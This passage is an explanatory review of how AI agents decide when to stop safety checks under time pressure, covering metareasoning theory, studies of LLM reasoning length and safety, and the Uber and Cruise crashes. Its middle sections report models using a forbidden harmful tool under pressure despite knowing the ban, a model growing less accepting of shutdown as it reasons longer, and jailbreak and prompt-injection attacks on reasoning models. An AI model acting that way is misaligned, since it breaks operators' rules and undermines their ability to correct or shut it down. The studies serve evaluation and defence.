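The standard of evidence falls this far because missing the deadline is so harmful. If missing it did only a tenth as much harm as a wrong verdict, the agent should still be 97% sure before reporting at the later time. An agent with a safe default action or a good fallback can therefore reasonably keep demanding strong evidence until late in the window.

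An agent can also use its time to prepare an alternative instead of testing its current plan. In *On Risk and Time Pressure*, Carnehl and Schneider (2022) model an entrepreneur who has to reach a milestone before the money runs out. The entrepreneur can work on an initial idea that may be fundamentally flawed ("doing") or look for another approach ("thinking"). A new approach is less risky but still takes time to turn into a solution, so finding one is worth less as the deadline gets closer.

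If the entrepreneur is optimistic and has plenty of time, the best plan is to do, then think, then do again. Doing comes first because it may succeed quickly and save effort. When it keeps failing, the entrepreneur loses faith in the idea and starts to think. Near the deadline, too little time is left to use an alternative, so going back to the doubtful idea gives the best remaining chance. Without a deadline, the entrepreneur would never go back, and if there were no need to save effort, the entrepreneur would think first. A tighter deadline can also lead the entrepreneur to think first.

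The result doesn't tell an agent when to stop a safety check, because thinking in this model doesn't mean checking whether the first idea is sound. But it is relevant to when an agent should look for a fallback. If a fallback takes ten seconds to carry out, finding one with five seconds left doesn't help. The agent has to start looking earlier, while its main plan may still look promising.

### Stopping rules learned from experience

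Hansen and Zilberstein's table depends on good estimates of how runs develop, but many algorithms improve in jumps. In *Learning When to Quit*, Sung, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez (2021) studied planners that find a route for a robot and then shorten it. Such a planner may make no progress for a long time and then find a much shorter route, as in the example of the narrow gap. Sung and colleagues collected 4,500 training runs and let each one continue long enough to see when it should have stopped. They then trained neural networks to imitate those decisions, and built a table like Hansen and Zilberstein's.

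Each decision's score was wq − (1 − w)t, where q is the quality of the route on a scale from 0 to 1, t is the share of the time limit used and w is the weight on quality. Driving off immediately on the first route scores zero. With one common planner and a w of 0.8, choosing when to stop with perfect hindsight scored 0.677. The best learned rule scored 0.670, compared with 0.634 for stopping at a fixed quality and 0.575 for stopping at a fixed time.

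When time mattered more, with a w of 0.2, hindsight scored 0.096 and the best learned rule 0.079. Stopping at a fixed time did almost as well, at 0.072. Waiting for a fixed quality scored −0.283, so the robot would have done better to take the first route it found. A rule that waits for a set quality, such as "keep checking until you are 99% sure", has no protection against a run that never reaches it.

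These learned rules depended on knowing how much improvement was still possible. Sung and colleagues trained another network to predict the shortest possible route from a map. When they used the straight-line distance instead, the average score on one set of maps fell from 0.58 to 0.39. A safety check has no obvious equivalent of the shortest route that would show how much doubt a longer check could remove.

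Language models can learn to ration their reasoning too. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, trained small models with a reward based on the value of computation. For a question x, a correct answer y and a chain of reasoning z, the reward was

log P(y given x and z) − log P(y given x) − γ × (length of z)

where P is the probability that the model assigns to the answer and γ is the price of each token, or piece of text. Reasoning earned a reward only if it made the correct answer more likely by enough to cover its length. The models wrote four chains for each question, and the training kept those with above-average rewards.

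On average across several sets of questions, a model with 8 billion parameters scored 63.5% with 146 tokens of reasoning, compared with 61.9% and 215 tokens for a similar method that rewarded only correct answers. The models also wrote less on easy questions than on hard ones, so they had learned more than a general habit of brevity. But the penalty per token was the same for every question, so the training gave the models no practice at stopping sooner when delay is more dangerous, which a real-time agent would need to do.

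In *When Evidence is Sparse*, Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that is closer to a safety check. It follows a conversation or a language model agent's work and decides after each turn whether to warn of eventual failure. They tested it on customer support, appointment booking, requests for charity donations and two sets of agent tasks. Three language models rated how relevant each turn in the failed runs was to the failure. Only 4.7% to 11.3% of turns were rated highly relevant, and the first of these came, on average, 59% to 84% of the way through the run. For much of a run, then, the monitor has little evidence, as in the search for one file among 1,000.

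An operator can set the monitor's balance between accuracy and speed with a single number, α. Baidya and colleagues proved that for an ideal stopping policy, giving more weight to accuracy never leads to an earlier stop on the same run. If the penalty for waiting one more turn rises, the value of waiting falls while the value of stopping now stays the same. Stopping therefore remains the best choice wherever it already was, and becomes the best choice in some other situations. So on any given run, the policy with the higher penalty stops at the same turn or sooner.

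This ordering is useful because an operator who asks for more care will not accidentally get a monitor that warns sooner. The proof does not cover the monitor that Baidya and colleagues trained, but in their tests, higher values of α nearly always went with later warnings. The theorem also assumes that waiting a turn does the same harm whatever the truth is. In the network example, delay does harm only if there is a thief, so the theorem does not apply there directly.

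At its most accurate setting, the monitor was right in 78% to 94% of cases, depending on the task. Its training treated false alarms and misses as equally bad, which would be wrong for most of the hazards discussed so far. But it made each decision in 34 to 112 milliseconds, while the language model GPT-5.2 took about three to four seconds when Baidya and colleagues asked it for an estimate after each turn.

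### Deciding how long to think also takes time

An agent could limit its metareasoning by first working out how much that metareasoning is worth, but this also takes time, and deciding how much time to spend on it raises the same problem again. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* describes this infinite regress for agents that plan while the world changes. It proves that ideal metareasoning is not vastly harder than the planning itself, but it is still harder. Ideal metareasoning may also require running the planner to the end to find out what it would have achieved at each earlier moment, which uses up the time that stopping early would have saved.

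Conitzer and Sandholm showed in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* that even simple versions of this problem can be hard. In one example, a newspaper company has a few hours at night to improve its delivery routes in three cities. It knows exactly how much it would save in each city for any amount of computing time. With five hours, the most it can save is 2.5, for instance by spending three hours on one city and two on another. With six hours, it can save 4 by spending them all on the third city, where shorter runs would save little.

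An extra hour can therefore change the whole plan, and a company with many cities may have to compare a huge number of combinations. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that this problem is NP-complete. Nobody knows a method that solves any NP-complete problem quickly in every case, and a fast method for one would give a fast method for all of them. The company's problem becomes easy if each hour spent on a city brings less improvement than the hour before, because the company can then always give the next hour to the city where it helps most. A safety proof doesn't meet this condition, because it brings no benefit until it is finished.

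Conitzer and Sandholm next considered how an agent should choose which action to investigate. In their example, a robot can dig for gold, silver or copper at three different sites, or not dig at all, and has time for only some of its tests. The best policy is to test for silver first. If there is silver, the robot should test for gold next, because copper is worth less than silver and finding it wouldn't change the robot's choice. If there is no silver, it should test for copper. Finding the best first test is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in the class NP, even if each action has only one possible test with two outcomes. Conitzer and Sandholm also considered an agent that picks a limited number of tests to find out what state the world is in, and showed that this problem is probably harder still.

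These results are about the worst cases among problems of any size. An agent with four checks and ten seconds can compare all the ways of dividing the time in whole seconds. The proofs rule out a general method that is always quick and always right, unless the whole family turns out to be easy.

Some stopping problems have a formula for an answer. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, considered an algorithm whose answer is worth 1 − e<sup>−kt</sup> after t seconds, so that it improves quickly at first and then more slowly. If each second of delay costs c, the ideal time to stop is

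t\* = ln(k/c)/k

and if c is at least as large as k, the agent should act at once. With k at 0.1 and c at 0.04, the ideal time is 9.16 seconds. If delay becomes twice as costly, it falls to 2.23 seconds, about a quarter as long.

Horvitz and Breese included the time needed to apply the formula, which they put at a hundredth of a second. This hardly matters in their example, but it would if the calculation were slower. At the higher penalty for delay, thinking for 2.23 seconds is worth only about 0.02 more than acting at once. If the agent took longer than 0.27 seconds to work out when to stop, the added delay would outweigh that gain.

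They also studied metareasoning that makes the main computation faster, for example by finding a better way to set up the problem. In one of their models, planning raises the speed of the main computation at a steady rate, and speed and running time matter equally for the result. If the speed starts at k<sub>0</sub> and planning adds l to it every second, the main computation should run k<sub>0</sub>/l seconds longer than the planning, provided planning is worthwhile at all. The agent can therefore divide its time using simple arithmetic.

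The practical way to avoid the regress is to prepare the policy in advance, like the delivery robot's rule for low, dark shapes. When the alarm comes, the network program only has to look up its situation in a five-row table. Zilberstein used the same approach for programs with many parts, each an anytime algorithm. Dividing time among the parts is NP-complete in general. But a computer can work out the divisions beforehand, in time proportional to the size of the program, if no two parts share an intermediate result, better inputs always give better outputs, and no part has too many inputs.

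When an exact policy is too hard to compute, an approximate one may be only slightly worse. In *Effort Allocation for Deadline-Aware Task and Motion Planning*, Sung, Shperberg and colleagues (2024) considered a robot that must find a plan and carry it out before a deadline, such as when a bus leaves. They proved that dividing the planning time among the possible routes is NP-hard. In their experiments, a simple method that took almost no time did nearly as well as a much slower search.

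Preparing a policy also takes computing time. When Sung, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez added two more features of a run's history to their table of probabilities, its predictions improved, but the time needed to build it rose from eleven seconds to more than a day. A policy may also become outdated if delay becomes more or less harmful. Baidya and colleagues' monitor needed one training run to cover every balance between accuracy and speed, whereas the earlier method they compared it with needed a separate run for each, of about ten hours on a graphics processor. Their monitor may still need retraining if the agents it watches change.

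A prepared policy can fail in a situation its designers did not foresee, for instance by continuing to test indefinitely. A fixed time limit prevents endless testing and takes no time to apply. In the experiments with route planners, perfect hindsight would have improved on driving off at once, and stopping at a fixed time achieved at least 72% of that gain for every planner and every weight on quality.

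## Do language models behave more safely when they reason for longer?

The stopping rules described so far assume that a longer check is more reliable, at least on average. Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and they can use it to check whether a request or a planned action would cause harm. Researchers can test the assumption by varying the length of this reasoning and counting the errors.

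A miss here means the model carries out a harmful request, and a false alarm means it refuses a harmless one. A model that refuses everything has no misses, so an experiment has to count both errors to show that a longer check is better.

### Harm that takes some working out

Longer reasoning helps most when the harm is hard to see. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) split each of 100 harmful requests into parts and scattered them through a long document, so that a model had to piece the request together. In documents of 64,000 tokens, 15 models gave safe responses 95% of the time on average when the request appeared whole, but 42% when they had to piece it together. Poor comprehension doesn't explain the gap, because OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b correctly pieced together 95% to 100% of harmless requests scattered in the same way.

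The gpt-oss models have low, medium and high settings for reasoning effort. For the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, the share of safe responses to scattered requests was 27.0% at low effort, 64.6% at medium and 80.4% at high. With the longest documents, the figures were 12%, 40% and 63%. On the easiest version of the task, with no surrounding text, they were 72%, 91% and 92%, so high effort added almost nothing over medium.

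For gpt-oss-20b, Fu and colleagues also classified the reasoning behind the unsafe responses, using documents of 16,000 tokens.

| Reasoning effort | Average length of reasoning | Safe responses | Unsafe, harm not recognised | Unsafe, despite a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 311 characters | 7% | 72.7% | 20.3% |
| Medium | 1,949 characters | 60% | 21.7% | 17.7% |
| High | 3,884 characters | 76% | 13.0% | 10.0% |

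Going from low to medium effort gained about 3.2 percentage points for every 100 characters of reasoning, and going from medium to high gained about 0.8. The second increase is therefore worthwhile only if the delay from 100 more characters does less than 0.8% as much harm as an unsafe response would. Even that threshold is generous, because the table includes only misses and doesn't show how many harmless requests the model began to refuse as its effort rose.

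OpenAI had found a similar pattern with attacks on its early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, gave the models arithmetic problems with a marked passage they were supposed to ignore. An attacker used the passage to push them towards a particular wrong answer. Stronger attacks succeeded more often, but at any given strength, the success rate tended towards zero as the models reasoned for longer. Longer reasoning also stopped most attacks that hid instructions in web pages. The models had no special training against any of these attacks.

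The improvement was not always steady. In some of the arithmetic tests, attacks succeeded more often with a little reasoning than with almost none, probably because the model needed some computation to follow the attacker's instructions.

Forty human testers also tried to make o1-preview break its content rules at five levels of reasoning. They needed 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, about 16 at each of the middle three, and 22.6 at the highest. Zaremba and colleagues then tried each successful attack at the other levels. These attacks worked 36% of the time at the lowest level and 21%, 20% and 19% at the top three. By that measure, reasoning beyond the third level added little protection.

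More reasoning made little difference when the rule was unclear. An attacker could rephrase a harmful request until it was debatable whether answering would break the policy, and the model would then often answer, however long it had reasoned. Longer reasoning can help a model apply a clear rule more reliably, but it can't settle a question that the rule leaves open, such as whether a general account of how fraud works counts as helping with fraud.

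### Requests that the model judges at once

When a request is stated openly, whether the model refuses may be decided before it writes any reasoning. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) gave 2,500 harmful and 2,885 harmless prompts to four downloadable models: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and gpt-oss-20b. They trained a simple classifier to predict whether a model would refuse, using its internal state at the first token of its reasoning. Given one prompt the model later refused and one it later answered, the classifier correctly identified which was which 84% to 95% of the time.

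They also cut each chain of reasoning after a fifth of its usual length and had the model finish its response eight times. If q is the share of refusals among the eight, 4q(1 − q) measures how much they disagree. It is 0 when all eight are the same and 1 when they split evenly. The average was below 0.2 for every model. If this value were the same for every prompt, about 95 responses in 100 would agree.

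Between 15% and 34% of the chains switched at least once between leaning towards refusal and towards compliance. Of these switches, 71% to 92% had no statistically significant effect on the outcome, though they could make the reasoning look like a real weighing of both sides.

Ri and colleagues then compared the models with reasoning switched on and off, sampling 32 responses to each prompt in each condition. The majority verdict stayed the same for 70% to 97% of prompts. Where it changed, no model improved on both errors. With reasoning on, three of the models tended to comply more with both harmful and harmless requests, while gpt-oss-20b tended to refuse more of both. This resembles moving the decision threshold in the network example, which trades misses for false alarms without giving the program any new information about the transfer.

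Adding safety reminders to the reasoning mostly lowered the threshold for refusing, too. A short reminder at the start cut Olmo-3-7B-Think's compliance with harmful requests from 70.6% to 30.7%, but raised its rate of wrongful refusals from 21.2% to 49.1%.

These results seem to conflict with Fu and colleagues', because both groups tested gpt-oss-20b. Part of the explanation may be that this model becomes more reluctant to answer any request when it reasons, which would look like an improvement in an experiment that used only harmful requests. But the share of responses in which it failed to recognise the harm also fell from 72.7% to 13.0%, which suggests that reasoning for longer helped it detect harm. The more likely explanation is that the tasks differ. A model can judge an openly stated request while reading it, but it has to piece a scattered request together before judging it.

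A verdict that settles early can still be wrong. Ri and colleagues chose harmful prompts that were difficult, and Qwen3-8B complied with 86.9% of them. On such prompts, an agent that stopped checking as soon as its verdict settled would save time but still make nearly all the mistakes it would have made by finishing the check.

### When longer reasoning makes things worse

Zaremba and colleagues found that setting a model to reason for longer made attacks less successful on average. But within every setting except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model reasoned longest than in cases of median length. In these longest cases, the models seemed to be stuck in unproductive loops. A real-time agent whose check is taking far longer than usual should therefore consider deferral or a fallback, rather than simply assume that more time will settle the matter.

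Gema, Hägele and colleagues made the same distinction in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025). They asked models to count two objects, such as an apple and an orange, in a text padded with irrelevant mathematical statements. When instructions made Claude Opus 4 reason for longer, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90%. DeepSeek R1's accuracy did not fall when it was instructed to reason for longer. But when it chose its own length and the text held five distractions, its accuracy was 70% in the shortest of five responses to each question and 30% in the longest.

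Reasoning for longer can also lead a model to rely on the wrong evidence. When Claude Opus 4 predicted students' grades without reasoning first, it based its answers mainly on hours of study, which were the best predictor. As it reasoned for longer, it gave more weight to sleep and stress. Showing it 8 or 16 examples of students with their real grades largely corrected this. Past cases with known outcomes might improve a safety check in the same way, but the experiment didn't test that.

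The evidence that longer reasoning worsens a model's values is thinner. Gema and colleagues used 15 sets of multiple-choice questions related to safety, and most showed flat or erratic trends, except for a set about being switched off. As Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned for longer, the share of its answers that accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47%. The share rose from 72% to 76% for OpenAI's o3 and barely changed for DeepSeek R1. The researchers singled out this set because its trend was clear, so the trend may be partly due to chance. The answers also show only what a model writes about a hypothetical event, which may differ from what it would do.

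### Cutting the reasoning short

An agent that runs out of time has to use whatever its reasoning has produced so far. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) stopped models between 10% and 90% of the way through their usual reasoning and made them answer. Accuracy mostly rose with the amount of reasoning completed, which makes these models roughly interruptible in the sense used for anytime algorithms. The tasks were mathematics and programming, so the results apply to safety checks only by analogy.

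Interrupting the models did not always save time, however. On hard problems, models that had to stop early often continued reasoning inside the answer, which could be ten times its normal length. In programming tasks, they did this in code comments. An agent that interrupts a check and allows two seconds for a verdict could miss its deadline, so it needs a limit on the answer as well as on the reasoning.

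In other tests, the researchers inserted a correction to the problem, such as a changed number, while the model was reasoning. Accuracy fell by as much as 60% when the correction came late. The model often doubted the correction and kept working on the original problem. Adding a statement in the model's own voice that it had verified the correction solved this on the easier math problems but only partly on the harder ones.

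A safety check with this fault could be careful but based on a situation that no longer exists. But an attacker could easily mislead a model that accepts every correction, so the agent needs some way to tell where a correction came from.

### Being told that time is short

A cut-off reduces the time a model has to compute, whether or not the model knows about it in advance. Telling a model to hurry doesn't limit that time, but may change how the model uses it. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues tested the effect of hurrying separately by inserting an instruction to answer faster, without setting a limit.

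On easy problems, the instruction did little harm. On harder ones, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b sometimes abandoned their reasoning within a few tokens and gave a wrong answer, a behavior the researchers called "panic". Accuracy fell by up to 30%, and panic accounted for as much as 80% of the loss. Asking for brevity from the start did not protect against it. On one set of competition problems, Qwen3-8B panicked in 3.8% of cases when it reasoned normally and in 13.1% when told to keep its reasoning terse.

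In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) studied how stated pressure affects models' conduct. They gave 12 models simulated jobs in areas such as computer security and biology. Each agent had a safe tool and a harmful one that could do the same job. Its instructions prohibited the harmful tool and explained what damage it would do. The safe tool always returned an error, so the agent could finish the job only by breaking the rule. The agent then received up to 12 messages of increasing pressure, with up to 12 turns to respond to each.

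Every run used one of six kinds of pressure: shortage of time, financial loss, shortage of resources, threats to the agent's own survival, offers of more power, and hints that nobody was watching. On average, the models used the forbidden tool in 18.6% of scenarios before any pressure and in 46.9% by the end of the messages. o3's rate rose from 2.2% to 10.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 37.1% to 79.0%.

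Pressure may not explain all of this rise, because the later figure also reflects more opportunities to use the tool. A model with a constant 2.2% chance of using it at each of the 13 stages would reach 25% by the end, which is higher than o3's figure. The evidence for an effect of pressure is stronger for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which rose from 3.7% to 77.8%, while a constant rate would have produced only about 39%. The timing also suggests that the pressure messages had an effect, since more than 90% of GPT-4o's forbidden calls came immediately after one.

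The 28-point rise is an average over separate runs for six kinds of pressure, so it makes little sense to ask what share of it came from time pressure. All six kinds increased use of the forbidden tool, with similar ranges of results but different medians. The time messages also didn't isolate the effect of a deadline. As the deadline shrank from more than six months to less than an hour, the messages also made the consequences of delay worse and tightened supervision, from monthly progress checks to one every second.

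A longer check might not have helped these agents. When Sehwag and colleagues asked these models whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tool, the models correctly answered "no" more than 99% of the time, but they didn't act on that judgment. When an agent fails this way, something else has to block the action, such as a program that withholds the tool until a separate check approves its use.

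Giving the harmful tool an innocent-sounding name also raised its average use from 46.9% to 64.2%, even though the warnings about it were the same.

### The shape of the performance profile

When a model has to work out that something is harmful, or when an attack tries to make it break a clear rule, the performance profile seems to rise steeply and then level off. It levels off later for harder tasks, so an agent should allow more time for a long document or a complicated plan than for a single plain instruction. For a plain instruction, the profile is close to flat after the first fifth of the reasoning, and perhaps from the start. If the rule is ambiguous, the profile may stay flat however long the model reasons, and the time is better spent asking someone what the rule means.

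A designer needs separate curves for misses and false alarms. If misses fell as fast as false alarms rose, a single accuracy figure could stay level while the agent became much more cautious. That trade-off might be good for the delivery robot but bad for the ventilator program.

It is unclear how far these curves apply to the leading models of late 2026, because none of the experiments covers them. Reasoning has, however, helped against attacks in more than one model family. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found this benefit in smaller downloadable models such as DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, but also found that longer reasoning consistently made models less robust when the intermediate steps were accessible. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning adds more robustness to models that are already robust. If that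 pattern holds, newer models with better safety training should gain more from a longer check than o1-preview did.

Error rates carry over poorly from one model to another. In Fu and colleagues' results for requests scattered through the longest documents, safe responses average 16% for GPT-4.1, 61% for GPT-5.1 and 78% for GPT-5.2. Across a similar upgrade, the average for Google's models fell from 22% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 6% for Gemini 3 Flash. General ability is not a reliable guide either, since it had almost no correlation with the use of forbidden tools in *PropensityBench*. A designer who replaces the model in an agent should measure the new model's profile before relying on the old time limits.

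## When is waiting more dangerous than acting?

The world may change permanently during a longer safety check, even when that check gives a better verdict. Economists have worked out when waiting is still the cautious choice for decisions such as whether to dam a valley.

### The value of keeping a choice open

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, the economists Arrow and Fisher (1974) gave a reason to delay an irreversible action. If better information is coming, anyone who acts now gives up the chance to use it. Claude Henry made the same argument that year.

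Suppose a government can dam a valley now or in ten years. The dam brings a benefit of 10 in each decade. Left wild, the valley is worth 8 in the first decade. In the second decade, the wild valley is worth 25 if a rare plant there turns out to have a medical use, which has a probability of 0.3, and 2 if it doesn't. Botanists will know the answer by the end of the first decade.

| Plan | First decade | Second decade, on average | Total |
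|---|---|---|---|
| Dam now | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Dam in ten years, whatever the botanists find | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Never dam | 8 | 8.9 | 16.9 |
| Wait for the botanists, then decide | 8 | 14.5 | 22.5 |

A planner who forgets about the botanists compares the first three plans and builds at once. The fourth plan is better, because the government keeps the valley if the plant is useful and builds the dam if it isn't.

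The information raises the value of waiting from 18 to 22.5. Economists call this difference of 4.5 the quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Waiting also loses 2, because the dam would have brought more than the wild valley in the first decade, so the net gain is 2.5. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, separated the value of learning if the valley stays wild (here 4.5) from the net value of keeping it wild when learning is possible (here 2.5), because the two are easy to confuse. An agent makes the same calculation when it subtracts the loss caused by delay from the benefit of a check.

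Waiting loses its advantage if the government could remove the dam after ten years at no cost and the valley would recover completely. It could build now, collect 10, and still choose the better use for the second decade, a plan worth 24.5. Waiting also loses its advantage if the botanists will never find out, because the government then gives up 2 and learns nothing.

### When waiting is irreversible too

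Now suppose the river may flood a town during the first decade, causing a loss of 30 that the dam would prevent. If the probability of a flood is q, waiting is worth 2.5 − 30q more than building. The government should build at once if q is above one in twelve, even though the botanists' answer is still coming and the dam is permanent.

The OECD notes that both the benefits at stake and the costs of a policy can be irreversible. In climate policy, a government that delays cutting emissions may lose an ecosystem for good, while one that acts early may spend money on equipment it can't resell. As with the ventilator, acting and waiting can both do permanent harm, so the government has to compare the two losses and judge whether the information will arrive in time.

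A real-time agent has to make the same comparison in seconds, and two accidents involving driverless cars show how badly it can go wrong by waiting too long or acting too soon.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 44 mph, with an operator behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's records. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact.

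| Seconds before impact | The software's label for her | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown, alternating | Alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
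| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its label and its earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever the label changed. It treated unknown objects as stationary. Once a "vehicle" or "bicycle" had kept its label for a moment, the software expected it to travel along its lane with the traffic. It never labelled the woman a pedestrian, and its design gave pedestrians the goal of crossing the road only near a crosswalk. It might still have predicted her path if it had tracked her consistently.

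Checks usually improve with time because each step builds on the one before. This check kept discarding its earlier results, so after four seconds it had produced little more information about the woman's movement than it had at the start. It also depended heavily on whether she was classified as a vehicle, a bicycle or a pedestrian, which made little difference to the choice because a car has to avoid all three. Her successive positions could have shown that she was crossing towards the car's lane, however she was classified.

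At 1.5 seconds before the impact, the software planned to steer round the woman to the right. By 1.2 seconds, she was fully in the car's path and there was no longer room to pass. The software detected an emergency but delayed braking for one second.

Uber called this pause "action suppression". It began whenever avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s² or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. During the pause, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. Uber told investigators it had added the pause because false alarms might otherwise cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres.

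That worry was reasonable, because a car that brakes hard for nothing may be hit from behind. Other vehicles had run into the back of Uber's self-driving test cars 25 times in the previous year and a half, though the figures don't show how many of those cars had braked suddenly. But at that speed, a one-second pause was justified only if it was very good at catching false alarms. Suppose a needless emergency stop causes a loss of F, a second's delay in a real emergency adds a loss of D, and p is the share of alarms that are real. Even a pause that caught every false alarm would be worthwhile only if (1 − p)F is greater than pD. If D is a thousand times F, the pause does more harm than good once more than about one alarm in a thousand is real.

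The rule for what came after the pause made matters worse. The car would brake if braking within the limits could then prevent the collision. Otherwise it would only sound an alert and slow down gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard to make a collision less severe. The pause began only when the limits were already too low to prevent a collision, so unless the hazard went away or somebody intervened, waiting could only make the collision harder to avoid. In Tempe, the car covered nearly 19 of the remaining 22 metres during the one-second pause. The woman was still in its path when the pause ended, so the software planned a gradual slowdown and sounded the alert, 0.2 seconds before the impact.

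The operator was Uber's main safeguard in an emergency, but the car gave no alert when the pause began. The operator had been streaming a television show on a phone and looked up about one second before the impact. The NTSB named this distraction as the probable cause of the crash, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. It judged that briefly holding back a planned manoeuvre might be technically reasonable in a system still under development, but that doing so while also ruling out hard braking to make a crash less severe reduced safety.

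### What braking could still have done

The next table uses the recorded speeds to estimate roughly how much the lost second affected the speed of impact. The figures are simple arithmetic, not NTSB findings. The car was travelling at 43.2 mph when the pause began and, having begun to slow for a turn, hit the woman at 39 mph. It covered about 22.3 metres in between. Each row shows how fast the car would have been going at the same point if it had started braking when the pause began.

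| Braking from 1.2 seconds before the impact | Speed at the point of impact |
|---|---|
| What happened | 39 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², building at 5 m/s³ (Uber's limits at the time) | about 35 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², building at 20 m/s³ | about 23 mph |
| 7 m/s² at once | about 17.5 mph |
| 9 m/s² at once (the car's full braking power) | stops 1.6 metres short |

The fourth row uses v² = u² − 2as. With a starting speed u of 19.3 m/s, braking a of 7 m/s² and a distance s of 22.3 metres, the impact speed v is 7.8 m/s, or 17.5 mph. That impact has about a fifth of the energy of one at 39 mph. The last row is too optimistic because real brakes need time to take hold. A delay of a tenth of a second would use up the margin.

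Removing the pause alone would have achieved little, because Uber also limited how fast braking could build up, and the car would still have hit the woman at about 35 mph. The limit kept rides smooth and reduced the effect of false alarms, but it also prevented the car from braking fully in the time it had left.

Braking earlier would have helped far more. Even within Uber's limits, the car could have stopped if it had begun to brake about 2.2 seconds before the impact, one second before it recognised the emergency. By then its sensors had been detecting the woman for more than three seconds. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped by braking fully about two seconds before the impact. That estimate is more cautious than the last row of the table. The NTSB seems to have counted back only the 2.1 seconds the car needs to stop, without allowing for the extra time a braking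 car takes to reach the same point.

Braking earlier would also have given the woman more time to get clear. A car braking at 7 m/s² from the start of the pause would have arrived nearly half a second later than the real one, and at a normal walking pace she would have been about 60 centimetres further across. Volvo, which built the car, found a larger effect when it simulated its own emergency braking system, which Uber had switched off to keep it from interfering with Uber's system. The Volvo system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before the impact. In 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement, slowing the car gave her time to get clear, and in the other three the car hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so it probably overstates somewhat how well the system would have worked.

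### What Uber changed

Uber removed the pause in stages, first shortening it and testing the effect. It also let the car brake hard to make a collision less severe when it could not prevent one, and raised the limit on how quickly braking could increase, from 5 to 20 m/s³. In the table, the higher limit lowers the impact speed from about 35 to about 23 mph.

Other changes gave the car a better chance of recognising danger before the last second. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object, and it allowed for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. Uber worked with Volvo to keep Volvo's emergency braking on during tests. Uber also put a second person back in each car and installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away from the road for several seconds.

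Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through its newer software. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began to brake more than four seconds before it. Uber ran this test itself, on a case its engineers knew well, so the result is better evidence that they fixed these faults than that the car had become safe in general.

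Uber also reported that removing the pause had not led to more hard braking for false alarms, which were the reason for the pause. That is encouraging, but the new tests took place on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. A car braking at 7 m/s² stops in about 9 metres from 25 mph, compared with 29 metres from 45 mph. The slower car can wait until a hazard is much closer before braking, so it has more time to rule out false alarms. The better tracking may also have prevented some of them.

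### The robotaxi that moved too soon

On 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi made the opposite error in San Francisco. A human driver in the next lane hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her in front of the taxi. The taxi braked, ran over her and stopped. It then drove on for about 20 feet with her underneath.

Cruise (2024) released an analysis of the causes by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The car stopped 1.78 seconds after it first touched the woman and was moving again 0.05 seconds later. It reached 7.7 mph before its final stop, 8.8 seconds after the first contact.

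The car had detected a collision, but its software misjudged where the woman was. Just before the impact, the laser sensors used for this judgment detected only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, so the software classified the impact as a side collision. The car was programmed to make an emergency stop and stay put after a frontal collision, but to pull over to the outermost lane, out of the traffic, after a side collision. It was already in that lane, but its map was wrong, so it drove on to find a better place to stop.

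Pulling over was a planned fallback, but it was also the one action that could make the woman's injuries much worse. Standing still, the car's default action, was close to harmless. Suppose blocking a lane for a minute does 1 unit of harm and driving on with a person under the car does 10,000. If a minute is long enough to find out where the person is, waiting is worthwhile whenever the chance that someone is underneath is above one in ten thousand. When the car has just hit something that may have been a person, the estimated chance should be far higher than that.

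A camera on the car's left side also provided useful evidence, showing the woman's feet and lower legs from the collision until the final stop. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and not driven on without investigating. The car stopped when it did only because her body was resisting its movement, which made the wheels turn unevenly and triggered a fault response. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that it might otherwise have gone on for up to 100 feet. Carrier Management (2024) reported that the woman survived with injuries.

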